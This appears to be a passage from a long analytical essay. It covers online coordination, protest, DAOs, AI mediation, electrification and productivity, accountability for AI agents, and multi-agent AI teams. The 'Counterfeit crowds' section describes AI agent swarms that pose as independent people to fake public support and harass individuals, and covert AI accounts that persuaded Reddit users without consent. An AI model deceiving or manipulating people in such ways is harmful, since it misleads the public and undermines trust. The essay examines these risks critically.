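The writer Clay Shirky made a broader forecast in *Here Comes Everybody*, first published in 2008. He thought the internet had opened up all the tasks that weren't worth an organisation's overheads. Shirky called the level below which these tasks fall the "Coasean floor", as the security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *Here Comes Everybody Review*. The book opens with a task no organisation would have found worth the trouble, recovering one woman's lost phone. She discovered that a girl in Queens was using it, and her friend Evan Guttman put the story on a web page. Strangers joined in, and the New York police, who had recorded the phone as lost, eventually treated it as stolen and made an arrest.

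Shirky was less confident about harder tasks. He ranked group activity by difficulty, from sharing through cooperation to collective action, where a group's decision has to bind its members. He wrote that "removal of technological limits has exposed a second set of social ones". Slee (2008) complained in a review that the book hardly examined these social limits. He asked why, if forming a group had become so easy, there was so little coherent protest against the Iraq war compared with earlier wars.

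### Who runs a wiki

Even successful online groups need somebody to settle arguments. On a wiki, a website that its readers can edit, administrators can delete pages and block users. A wiki can appoint any number of administrators at no cost, so it is a good place to look for shared power. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) used wikis to test the "iron law of oligarchy", which the sociologist Robert Michels proposed early in the twentieth century after watching small groups of leaders take control of democratic parties as the parties grew.

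Shaw and Hill began with 76,473 wikis hosted by Wikia, on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle. They kept the largest 1% and dropped those with corrupted data, which left 683. They had a record of every edit from 2004 to April 2010, more than 33 million. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators.

Shaw and Hill tested what changed from week to week as each wiki gained contributors. As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. For each 2.7-fold increase in contributors, the odds of an appointment in a given week fell by 19%, so growth from 100 to 2,000 contributors would cut the odds by almost half. Existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about rules and policy, while other people edited those pages no more than before. Administrators also undid more edits by experienced contributors, whose work others had mostly accepted.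 Shaw and Hill treated these reversals as a sign that leaders and members wanted different things.

The direction of these results is clearer than their importance. The last two increases amounted to fractions of an edit a week. The calculation for appointments compares wikis with the same current activity, and busier wikis appointed more administrators, so a wiki that became busier as it grew might appoint them as often as before. Reversals may also have increased because experienced people argued more as the easy pages filled up. Some wikis stayed much more democratic than others, and Konieczny, who studied Wikipedia itself, found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. Still, early members held on to formal power in groups where sharing it cost nothing and anyone could join, so the technology alone did not make these groups equal. Shaw and Hill point out that the Occupy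 protest movement had modelled its organisation on wikis and similar projects.

### Protest without leaders

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who has spent years among protesters organising online, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that fast mobilisation lets a movement skip work that used to strengthen it. For the March on Washington in 1963, Bayard Rustin's team had to arrange buses, a sound system and tens of thousands of packed lunches for a crowd of about 250,000. The organisations behind the march had worked together for years and learned to settle disputes and choose spokesmen. Politicians who saw the crowd could infer that its organisers could do other difficult things. Today a hashtag can gather a crowd of the same size in a few days, so politicians can infer much less from its size.

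Tufekci's example is the occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began in May 2013 when a few people tried to stop builders from cutting down trees. When the Turkish government offered to talk, the occupiers had no agreed way of choosing delegates, and many in the park did not recognise the people whom the prime minister met first. The government offered to wait for a court ruling and hold a referendum. The occupiers discussed the offer in open forums and stayed. The police cleared them out on 15 June, though the park still exists. Tufekci calls this inability to change course after the first success a "tactical freeze". She attributes it only partly to technology, because many of the protesters distrusted leaders and did not want any.

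Protesters in Nepal got further in September 2025. After the government blocked 26 social media platforms, young people already angry about corruption took to the streets. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. Thousands of protesters then debated on Discord, a chat service built for gamers, and in an online poll chose a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, to lead an interim government. The president swore her in on 12 September. The protesters had made a political decision online within days, but they needed an army and a president willing to act on it. Anybody could join the chat, including people outside Nepal, so nobody could say whom the vote represented.

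Data from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, suggest that Nepal was unusual. Chenoweth counts mass campaigns that try to remove a government or win independence. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% of those since 2010, although more campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%.

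She gives most weight to changes in the campaigns themselves. They had become smaller, relied more on marches than on strikes, and more often had a violent fringe. They also used digital tools that bring people out more easily than they keep them together. But governments also changed, by watching protesters online, spreading false stories about them and learning from each other's mistakes. The success rate of armed rebellions also fell sharply, to 8%, and armed groups do not recruit mainly through social media. This suggests that stronger governments explain a good part of the fall. The regimes that survived the 1990s may also have been harder to topple. The data therefore fit Tufekci's argument but do not prove it, and they cannot show how the same campaigns would have done without the internet.

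### Rules that enforce themselves

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Members vote with tokens they hold, and the programs are meant to carry out the result without a manager or a court.

DAOs are good at pooling money. In November 2021 about 17,000 people, most of them strangers, put some $47 million into ConstitutionDAO in under a week to bid for an early printed copy of the US Constitution. They lost the auction, and getting a refund meant paying a network fee that would have used up much of a small contribution.

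Collective decision-making has gone less well. Johnnatan Messias and colleagues reported in 2023 that ten voters held 57.86% of the voting power in Compound, a lending service whose token holders vote on changes to its programs. On average, fewer than three voters were enough to supply half the votes a proposal needed. The analysis firm Chainalysis found in 2022 that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power across ten large DAOs.

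Turnout is low too. Uniswap, a currency exchange, held its first formal vote in October 2020, on a proposal to lower the number of votes required. About 98% of the votes were in favour, but the proposal failed because it needed 40 million votes, or 4% of all the tokens, and fell about 400,000 short. Many of the tokens had not yet been distributed, which explains part of the shortfall.

The joining condition predicts this result. A small holder's vote makes almost no difference, reading the proposal takes time, and voting on the blockchain requires a fee, so c is usually greater than what she gains from voting. The few large holders vote because their votes can affect the outcome.

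Automatic enforcement is risky because the programs carry out bad decisions as reliably as good ones. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to gain a controlling share of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and passed a proposal that emptied its funds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million without anyone breaking a rule of the program. In 2016 another attacker had exploited a flaw to take more than $50 million from the first well-known DAO. Although the DAO was supposed to enforce its own rules, its members had to rely on persuasion to recover the money. Most users of Ethereum, the blockchain the DAO ran on, agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the funds, while a minority refused and kept using the old one.

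### Agents that bargain for citizens

An AI agent could read every proposal and vote as its owner would, so taking part would require almost no effort. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, goes much further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay written in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that negotiates for them all day, based on their preferences. If a child with asthma lived on a street, a delivery lorry's agent would either pay the residents a clean-air fee or take another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a price.

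This would make finding people and pooling their contributions nearly free. Agents could also make conditional promises. Suppose each of the 10,000 river households instructs its agent to pay £50 only if all the others do. Every household's payment then decides the outcome, so p is 1 and each has reason to spend £50 to get £100. But any household can now block the scheme by demanding to pay less. If the agents require only 9,000 payments, no single household can block it, but each again has reason not to pay, hoping to be among the 1,000 who don't. Faster bargaining does not remove this trade-off between hold-outs and free riders.

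Private information causes another difficulty. Suppose a developer would gain £1.2 million from an ugly building that costs each of 100 nearby homeowners between nothing and £20,000, with losses spread evenly across that range. Their losses total about £1 million, so a deal could leave everybody better off. But only the owners know their own losses, and one exaggerated claim among 100 hardly changes the chance of a deal, so each has reason to claim £20,000. If they all do, the developer faces a bill of £2 million and gives up. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved more generally that if everyone must consent, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows.

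Krier expects absurd demands and suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and the club would make one offer with the same payment for all. If the club needs everyone's consent, the payment has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, and the total is again £2 million. If a majority can bind the rest, £10,000 each is enough for the building to go ahead, but the half of the owners who lose more than that are not fully compensated. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, which would discourage exaggeration. Majority rule and the tax both bring back the compulsion that Olson thought large groups needed. AI might reduce the need for compulsion by estimating each owner's loss from sales and other records, if the owners accepted the estimates.

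Krier thinks a state would still have to enforce the contracts, ban the sale of things nobody should be able to buy, and decide who starts with which rights. It matters a great deal whether residents must pay for clean air or the factory must pay to pollute it, because poor residents might sell cheaply a right they could never afford to buy. He also wants public money to provide a basic agent for anyone who could not afford one. His essay is a proposal and reports no trial. The experiments with trading agents matched one buyer with one seller, so they did not test the problems that arise in groups.

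### AI that drafts common ground

The evidence that AI can help groups make decisions is much better. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who argue freely and fairly can reach agreement. In groups of about five, people in Britain each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose the best drafts in a simulated election that counted every member equally. Members then ranked those drafts and criticised the winner, and the system produced a revision.

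In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with training and a bonus for writing the statement that the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better, but they took several minutes to write a statement, while the machine took seconds.

The process also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap rose by about eight percentage points, as if one person in 25 had changed sides. In one set of groups, the proportion in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions, so the rise came from the mediation. Agreement also seemed to rise when the group preferred the human mediator's statement,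 which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a good mediator, whether human or AI.

Although the machine is designed to win approval, its revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group, 36% against 29%. Members' own views still moved more often towards the majority. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the model caused the shifts. The machine does not check facts, however, so a group that starts with a false belief can end up agreeing on it.

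The largest similar use since then was less ambitious. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on some 4,000 proposals for the area's future. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results, and more than half of the proposals had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. The consultation had no comparison group, so it shows that the method works for thousands of people but not that it changes minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that there has been little empirical work on such tools.

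Agreeing was also easy in these experiments because nobody had to do anything afterwards. In the assembly, support for reaching net zero carbon emissions rose from 75% to 80%, but no one asked the participants to replace their boilers. Olson's households agreed unanimously about the river but still did not contribute their £50. An AI mediator helps most where a body that already has authority, such as a council, is waiting for the group's answer.

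### Counterfeit crowds

Many people decide whether to join a cause by looking at how many others have, so anyone who can fake supporters can influence their decision. Faking supporters did not require AI. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for about 8.5 million on one side, and a 19-year-old student had sent more than 7 million on the other. Much of the fraud was crude, with the same text appearing under huge numbers of names.

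Swarms of AI agents could remove that clue. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that keep lasting identities and memories, share a goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's replies, and need little human direction. One operator could run thousands of agents. They might spend months in different online communities before expressing the same opinion, so that members of opposing camps seem to have reached it separately. They could also pretend to be an outraged public and drive a journalist or candidate out of public life.

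Older operations achieved less than people feared. In Russia's campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election, 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human staff limited how much such a campaign could write and how quickly it could adapt, and AI removes both limits. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for several months, ending in early 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without the forum's members noticing. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The researchers dropped plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent. The accounts argued separately and did not pose as a movement, so the experiment shows that AI can pass as a person and persuade, but not that a coordinated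 swarm can shift an election. Schroeder and colleagues say the damage to democracy depends on how platforms and governments respond.

Real movements could suffer even if nobody believes the fakes. Suppose 6,000 people sign up for a march, and each will go only if at least 5,000 others seem likely to. If they think half the names are bots, they will expect only 3,000 people and stay home. Software that looks for suspicious coordination may not help, because genuine protests also spread in sudden bursts that are hard to tell from fake ones, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. A government could dismiss a real campaign as a swarm, or use a detector's result as a reason to delete it.

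Proposed remedies include ways for people to prove they are human while still posting anonymously, and small fees that would make it expensive to run thousands of accounts. Either would make counting supporters more reliable. But both raise the barriers to taking part, which the internet had done most to lower, and the burden would be heaviest for people without identity documents and for dissidents who fear being identified.

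## Why gains wait for changes in how people work together

Most forecasts of what new technology would do to managers, firms, planners and protest movements predicted more change than occurred. Their defenders can reply that the forecasts were early rather than wrong. A new technology often brings little benefit until people change their jobs, skills or procedures to suit it. These complementary changes, as economists call them, can take decades.

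In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in 1990 with a comparison to electricity, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity would also have looked like a disappointment in 1900. Some twenty years after the first practical light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

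### From one motor to one per machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, that all the shafts turned all day however few machines were working, and that one breakdown could stop the whole building.

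At first, owners replaced the engine and left everything else alone. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the usual shafts and belts. Such a change might save coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a large saving barely reduced the total.

Engineers next gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so a manager could run one department while the others stood idle. Eventually they put a motor on every machine. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through instead of going back and forth. With no shafts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor and the building could be lighter. Manufacturers quoted at an engineering meeting in 1901 often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same space, machines and workers,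 though these were enthusiasts describing their own purchases. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power.

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, and supplied 25% of the power for it in 1909 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that the combined productivity of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most factories shared.

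David attributed the wait mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts would lose money by scrapping it, and architects and engineers needed years to learn how to design its replacement. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave companies a reason to build new plants.

Some of the delay came from owners waiting for a power line or a loan, not from how people worked. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, collected factory records from North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified became more productive than those that did not, and their extra machinery and energy explain little of the gain. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were those owned by corporations, which could probably raise money more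 easily than partnerships.

The surge of the 1920s also had other causes. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices within a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and their workers stayed longer. Studies that Damron cites attribute a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electricity.

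So the reply is right about output, but it gives much less support to the forecasts about hierarchy. David and Wright think that a motor on each machine gave workers more room to specialise and use their own judgement, but the factories that gained so much in the 1920s did not get rid of their managers. In those same years, Du Pont's executives sat in their chart room comparing departments.

### Computers and the J-curve

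The best-known test of whether computers raise productivity more when firms also reorganise work is Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They matched records of computer use at about 300 large American firms with a survey of how the firms organised work, including how much say teams and individual workers had. Computers, reorganised work and new products tended to appear in the same firms, and each contributed more to productivity where the others were present. These firms also employed more skilled workers. In a 1998 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms combining computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. They warned that firms could end up worse off if they bought computers but kept their old ways of working.

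Well-run firms may have been better at everything, which would produce much the same pattern. In *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity*, Dostie and Jayaraman used a larger and more representative sample of workplaces. They found large returns to computers, but reorganisation sometimes complemented computers and sometimes substituted for them. The benefits of reorganisation also depended on the industry. They acknowledge that their data may have captured only short-run effects.

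Reorganising also distorts the productivity statistics, because accounts record a new computer as an investment but usually treat the time spent learning to use it as an ordinary expense. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce £100,000 a year. It buys a new system, and for two years ten staff spend all their time rewriting procedures and retraining colleagues. This example ignores the price of the system.

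| Year | Staff producing | Staff redesigning | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | £10.0m | £0 | £100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | £9.0m | £1.0m | £90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | £9.0m | £1.0m | £90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | £11.5m | £0 | £115,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10%, although the staff are working as hard as ever and have built valuable know-how. In the third year it is 15% above its starting level, but this overstates the improvement because the firm is now using £2 million of know-how that its books don't record. If wear and forgone interest on that know-how cost 15% a year, or £300,000, the true gain is 12%. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and rise the productivity J-curve, and found it in data on firms' investment in information technology.

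The J-curve can be used to excuse a failing project, because in its first two years a failing project looks the same as a promising one. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals near a large pool of health technology workers eventually cut their costs. Those without one still had substantially higher costs six years later and had gained little in return.

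American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, in the middle of three decades in which the number of managers, supervisors and their support staff nearly doubled. So faster productivity growth is not evidence that firms have fewer layers of management.

### What people can change alone

With AI, researchers can study the early part of this process using random assignment. The field experiment that measured how much email time an assistant saves, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* by Eleanor Dillon and co-authors, covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Some received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but their results came from software logs rather than from anyone's estimates of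 the time saved.

| Measure | Before | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | Down 3.6 |
| Half-hour or longer blocks free of email, hours a week | 26.2 | Up 4.0 |
| Email conversations answered a week | 13.6 | No clear change |
| Meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | No clear change |
| Hours to finish a document with several authors | 288 | Down 73 |

One worker can reorganise an inbox without asking anybody, while a shorter meeting needs everyone in it to agree. Dillon and co-authors think this explains most of the pattern. They found less support for another explanation, that Copilot made meetings more useful and people chose to do more in them, cancelling out any time saved. Workers answered as many emails as before, and the time they spent in recurring meetings did not change either. If anything, those with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or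 leave early, which a person can decide alone.

Work on shared documents could speed up before people changed how they work together, because an author can use AI to catch up with colleagues' edits without the colleagues doing anything differently.

If the need for agreement is the obstacle, meetings should change once a whole team has the tool. The researchers compared workers who had many close colleagues with Copilot to workers who had few, and found no clear difference. The test was weak, because even in the first group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

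Another experiment tested whether AI could replace a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop ideas for real products in a one-day workshop in 2024. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. The researchers gave some individuals and some pairs an assistant based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher for quality, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Individuals with AI also finished about 16% sooner than those without.

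On average, a person with a 2024 AI model did at least as well as two people without one. The AI appears to have supplied some of the missing partner's expertise. Without AI, researchers proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but that difference largely disappeared when they used it. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce one of the very best proposals. But the workshop ended with a proposal, so nobody had to persuade a factory to make the product or a finance director to pay for it. A large company does most of its coordinating at those later stages.

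Open-source programmers changed how they worked together when they got an AI assistant, without being told to. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues followed 187,489 developers for two years from July 2022. GitHub, the code-sharing site they used, made its Copilot coding assistant free for maintainers of the most popular projects, so the researchers could compare people just above and just below the cut-off for free access. Those with free access devoted about 12% more of their activity to coding and about 25% less to managing the project, and they worked more on their own. Early versions of Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3.

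A study of whole projects by Fangchen Song, Ashish Agarwal and Wen Wen found that projects using the same assistant received 5.9% more code but took 8% longer to agree on it and merge it. A project may therefore need more discussion even if each programmer needs less help. All these experiments tested assistants that answered requests. The agents of 2026 can do far more of the work unaided, so the work people must do as a group is a larger share of what remains.

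### More work than anyone can check

Software companies met this problem early because somebody normally reviews each change before it joins a shared program. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

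This is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic sells Claude. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. But such a large increase matters even if the value of the code grew far less. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. By an old rule of thumb, reviewers tend to miss faults when they read more than about 500 lines an hour, so reading all 4,500 carefully would take about nine hours a day. Even if engineers at Anthropic still review code, few can be reading every line.

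Evidence from outside the AI laboratories supports the same conclusion but is more limited. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, examined data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, and review time rose by 91%. The teams chose how much AI to use, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The figures also predate the strongest coding agents.

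The non-profit METR measured the whole job, including time spent checking what the AI had written. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers had to do anyway. They took 19% longer with AI, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, although they believed it had made them faster. By February 2026 METR had results from a second round with newer tools, in which returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers would no longer submit tasks they might have to do without AI. Checking evidently did not cancel out the individual gain. Neither round measured how long colleagues then took to review the results.

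Companies can check a sample instead of everything. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions a day, 2% of them wrong, and one person has eight hours to review them. She can spend less than half a minute on each decision, or look carefully at 50. If she picks the 50 at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that she finds no mistakes, while about 20 wrong decisions go out. Sampling works well for detecting whether the system is getting worse, but it does little for the customers who received the wrong decisions, so she would do better to look first at the decisions that could do the most harm. Other agents can take over some of the checking, but a person or a company still has to answer for the result.

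### Who answers for the work

A Canadian tribunal ruled on a small case of this kind in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800.

An AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or company has to be responsible for its work. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that this need limits how far agents can change the shape of companies. An agent can send a task to any supplier, but the duty to show evidence, review the work and defend it afterwards may have to stay where it was. They expect the outcome to depend on how much it costs to check the work and how easily a contract or a profession's rules allow responsibility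 to move.

| Work | Checking and responsibility | What Hydari and Muzaffar expect |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling figures out of documents | Easy to check, and a supplier can accept responsibility | Any agent can call on an outside service |
| Drafting and filing legal papers | A draft commits nobody, but a filed paper does | Outside service for drafts, with filing kept under one organisation's control |
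| Signing off a company's accounts | Hard to check, and the auditor cannot pass on the responsibility | Evidence, review and signature stay together |

This theory has illustrations but no measurements. It still suggests that a firm that buys most of its work from outside may need staff who understand that work well enough to sign off on it.

Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt". Companies used to put many of their rules into software that recorded who had changed what. With agents, an employee can write a rule in a sentence. Each of the forty car plants might tell its own agent when a cracked brake hose is serious enough to report. After a year there could be forty rules with no owner, tests or history. If a driver sued, head office would struggle to work out which rule had applied on the day.

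Naming a responsible person does not solve this by itself. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The reviewer with half a minute per decision is in that position. For her signature to be a real check, the company has to give her the time and evidence to judge the work and the authority to stop it, and all three slow the agents down.

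### Will it take forty years again?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish between progress in AI models, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. People have to learn new habits, organisations have to change their procedures, and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, particularly where mistakes can kill people, and cite David's history of electricity in support. They also expect directing and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, which is roughly what Anthropic now reports about its engineers.

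The fast adoption of generative AI seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor, but they reply that the number of people who have used it is a poor measure of how much they use it. In a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the share of American adults under 65 using generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release was about twice the share using the internet after a similar time. The same survey implied that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Companies have also been slower to adopt AI than their staff. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. Dillon and co-authors see the gap between surveys of workers and of firms as a sign that people take up AI before their employers have a plan for it.

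Those figures for hours are now more than two years old, and a 45-fold increase in code per engineer suggests more than occasional use. But programming at an AI company is about the most favourable case. Unlike in a hospital, the work is already digital, automatic tests catch many of the mistakes, and the people who build the tool are its first users.

Several causes of the delay with electricity also don't apply to AI. A company needs no new building or power line to use AI, and it can pay by the month instead of raising capital. AI can even do some of the rebuilding, by rewriting old software and drafting new procedures, so the dip in the J-curve could be much shorter than it was for computers. But AI does not reduce the work of deciding who may do what, and who answers for it, in the same way. Even if a firm drafts a new division of responsibility in an afternoon, it may still need a year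 to get its departments, insurers and regulators to accept it.

The change may appear in new firms before existing ones. In a note introducing the *'tech economics' directory* on his website, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that existing firms have built people so firmly into their processes that they must rethink those processes before they can benefit from automation. North Carolina's mills fit this argument, since those that had invested in water power electrified more slowly than those that ran on steam. Branwen adds that a crisis can make a long-available technology spread abruptly. If AI follows the same course, averages across all companies could move little for years, even as new firms organise themselves around AI agents from the start. These firms would have no old procedures to protect, though they would still need a person to sign the accounts.

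## How teams of AI agents coordinate

A new firm built around AI agents would still have to coordinate their work. Agents write quickly, work through the night and do not compete for promotion, so much of what makes coordination difficult among people might not apply to them. But an agent knows only what it learned in training and what it has been shown since, so agents on a team have to pass information to one another, and some of it can be lost each time. In experiments since 2025, teams have done far better than a single agent at some kinds of work and far worse at others.

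### One research question from start to finish

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team of agents that answers research questions. One example is a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

An orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, reads the question and makes a plan. It saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the lead agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). It then briefs several subagents, typically three to five, giving each a goal, a format for the answer, advice on sources and the limits of its task. The subagents search the web at the same time, and each summarises its findings in a report. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to send out more subagents.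 Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the task | The lead agent splits the question into parts | Two parts overlap, or nobody gets a part that matters |
| Pass on context | It writes a brief for each subagent | The brief omits something the lead agent had read |
| Work in parallel | Subagents search separately | One finds a fact that should change another's search, but cannot pass it on |
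| Merge | Subagents send condensed reports | A summary drops a doubt or a detail |
| Check | Another agent matches claims to sources | A topic that nobody researched has no claims to check |

When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent told its subagents simply to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Other early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers responded by writing rules for the lead agent, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research. The lead agent still had to wait for its slowest subagent, which delayed the work, and it could not redirect any of them in the meantime.

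In Anthropic's own test on research questions, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team reads and writes nearly four times as much text as one agent. In a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in results by itself. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, with the division of labour mainly a way to do so without exceeding the amount of text one agent can handle at once. Anthropic also warned that teams are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, such as most programming.

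### A formula for the cost of handoffs

Most of the losses in that run occur when text moves from one agent to another. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, names the cost of moving it "contextual transaction cost", by analogy with the transaction costs that Coase used to explain firms. For a single event, such as a lead agent sending out a brief, the formula is

CTC = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

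Here τ is the burden of tokens and delay, H records a handoff between agents, and C is the detail lost in summarising. D is the drift in meaning as text passes along, V is the work of checking, and G is the cost of governing the agents, for example by controlling what they may do. Each w is a weight that sets how much the item counts. Adding up every event gives the cost of a whole run. In Liu's account a team beats a single agent only if

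gains from specialising, working in parallel, diversity and checking > contextual transaction cost + computing cost + governance risk

The formula helps compare ways of organising a team. An orchestrator with ten subagents needs 20 handoffs in each round, ten briefs out and ten reports back. If the ten agents all reported to each other instead, they would need 90 handoffs. Using an orchestrator therefore lowers H, but it probably raises C, because the orchestrator loses more detail when it fits every report into its own summary.

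Liu's formula proposes what to count, but nobody has measured its weights. A lost detail, a minute's delay and a security risk have no common unit, so two engineers using different weights could reach opposite conclusions about the same team. Liu tested seven ways of organising agents in a simulation of 8,000 invented tasks. Committees and teams of managers and subordinates did worse than a single agent, while agents that shared a common store of evidence did better. Liu specified in advance what would make coordination worse, so the results mostly follow from those assumptions.

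Liu also ran small tests with real models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 12 runs, teams with a shared store of evidence scored 94 for quality and a single agent scored 92. The team's contextual transaction cost was about ten times as high, so its efficiency score, which accounts for that cost, was 45, compared with 81 for the single agent. But the single agent succeeded in all 12 runs, so a team had little room to do better.

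### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

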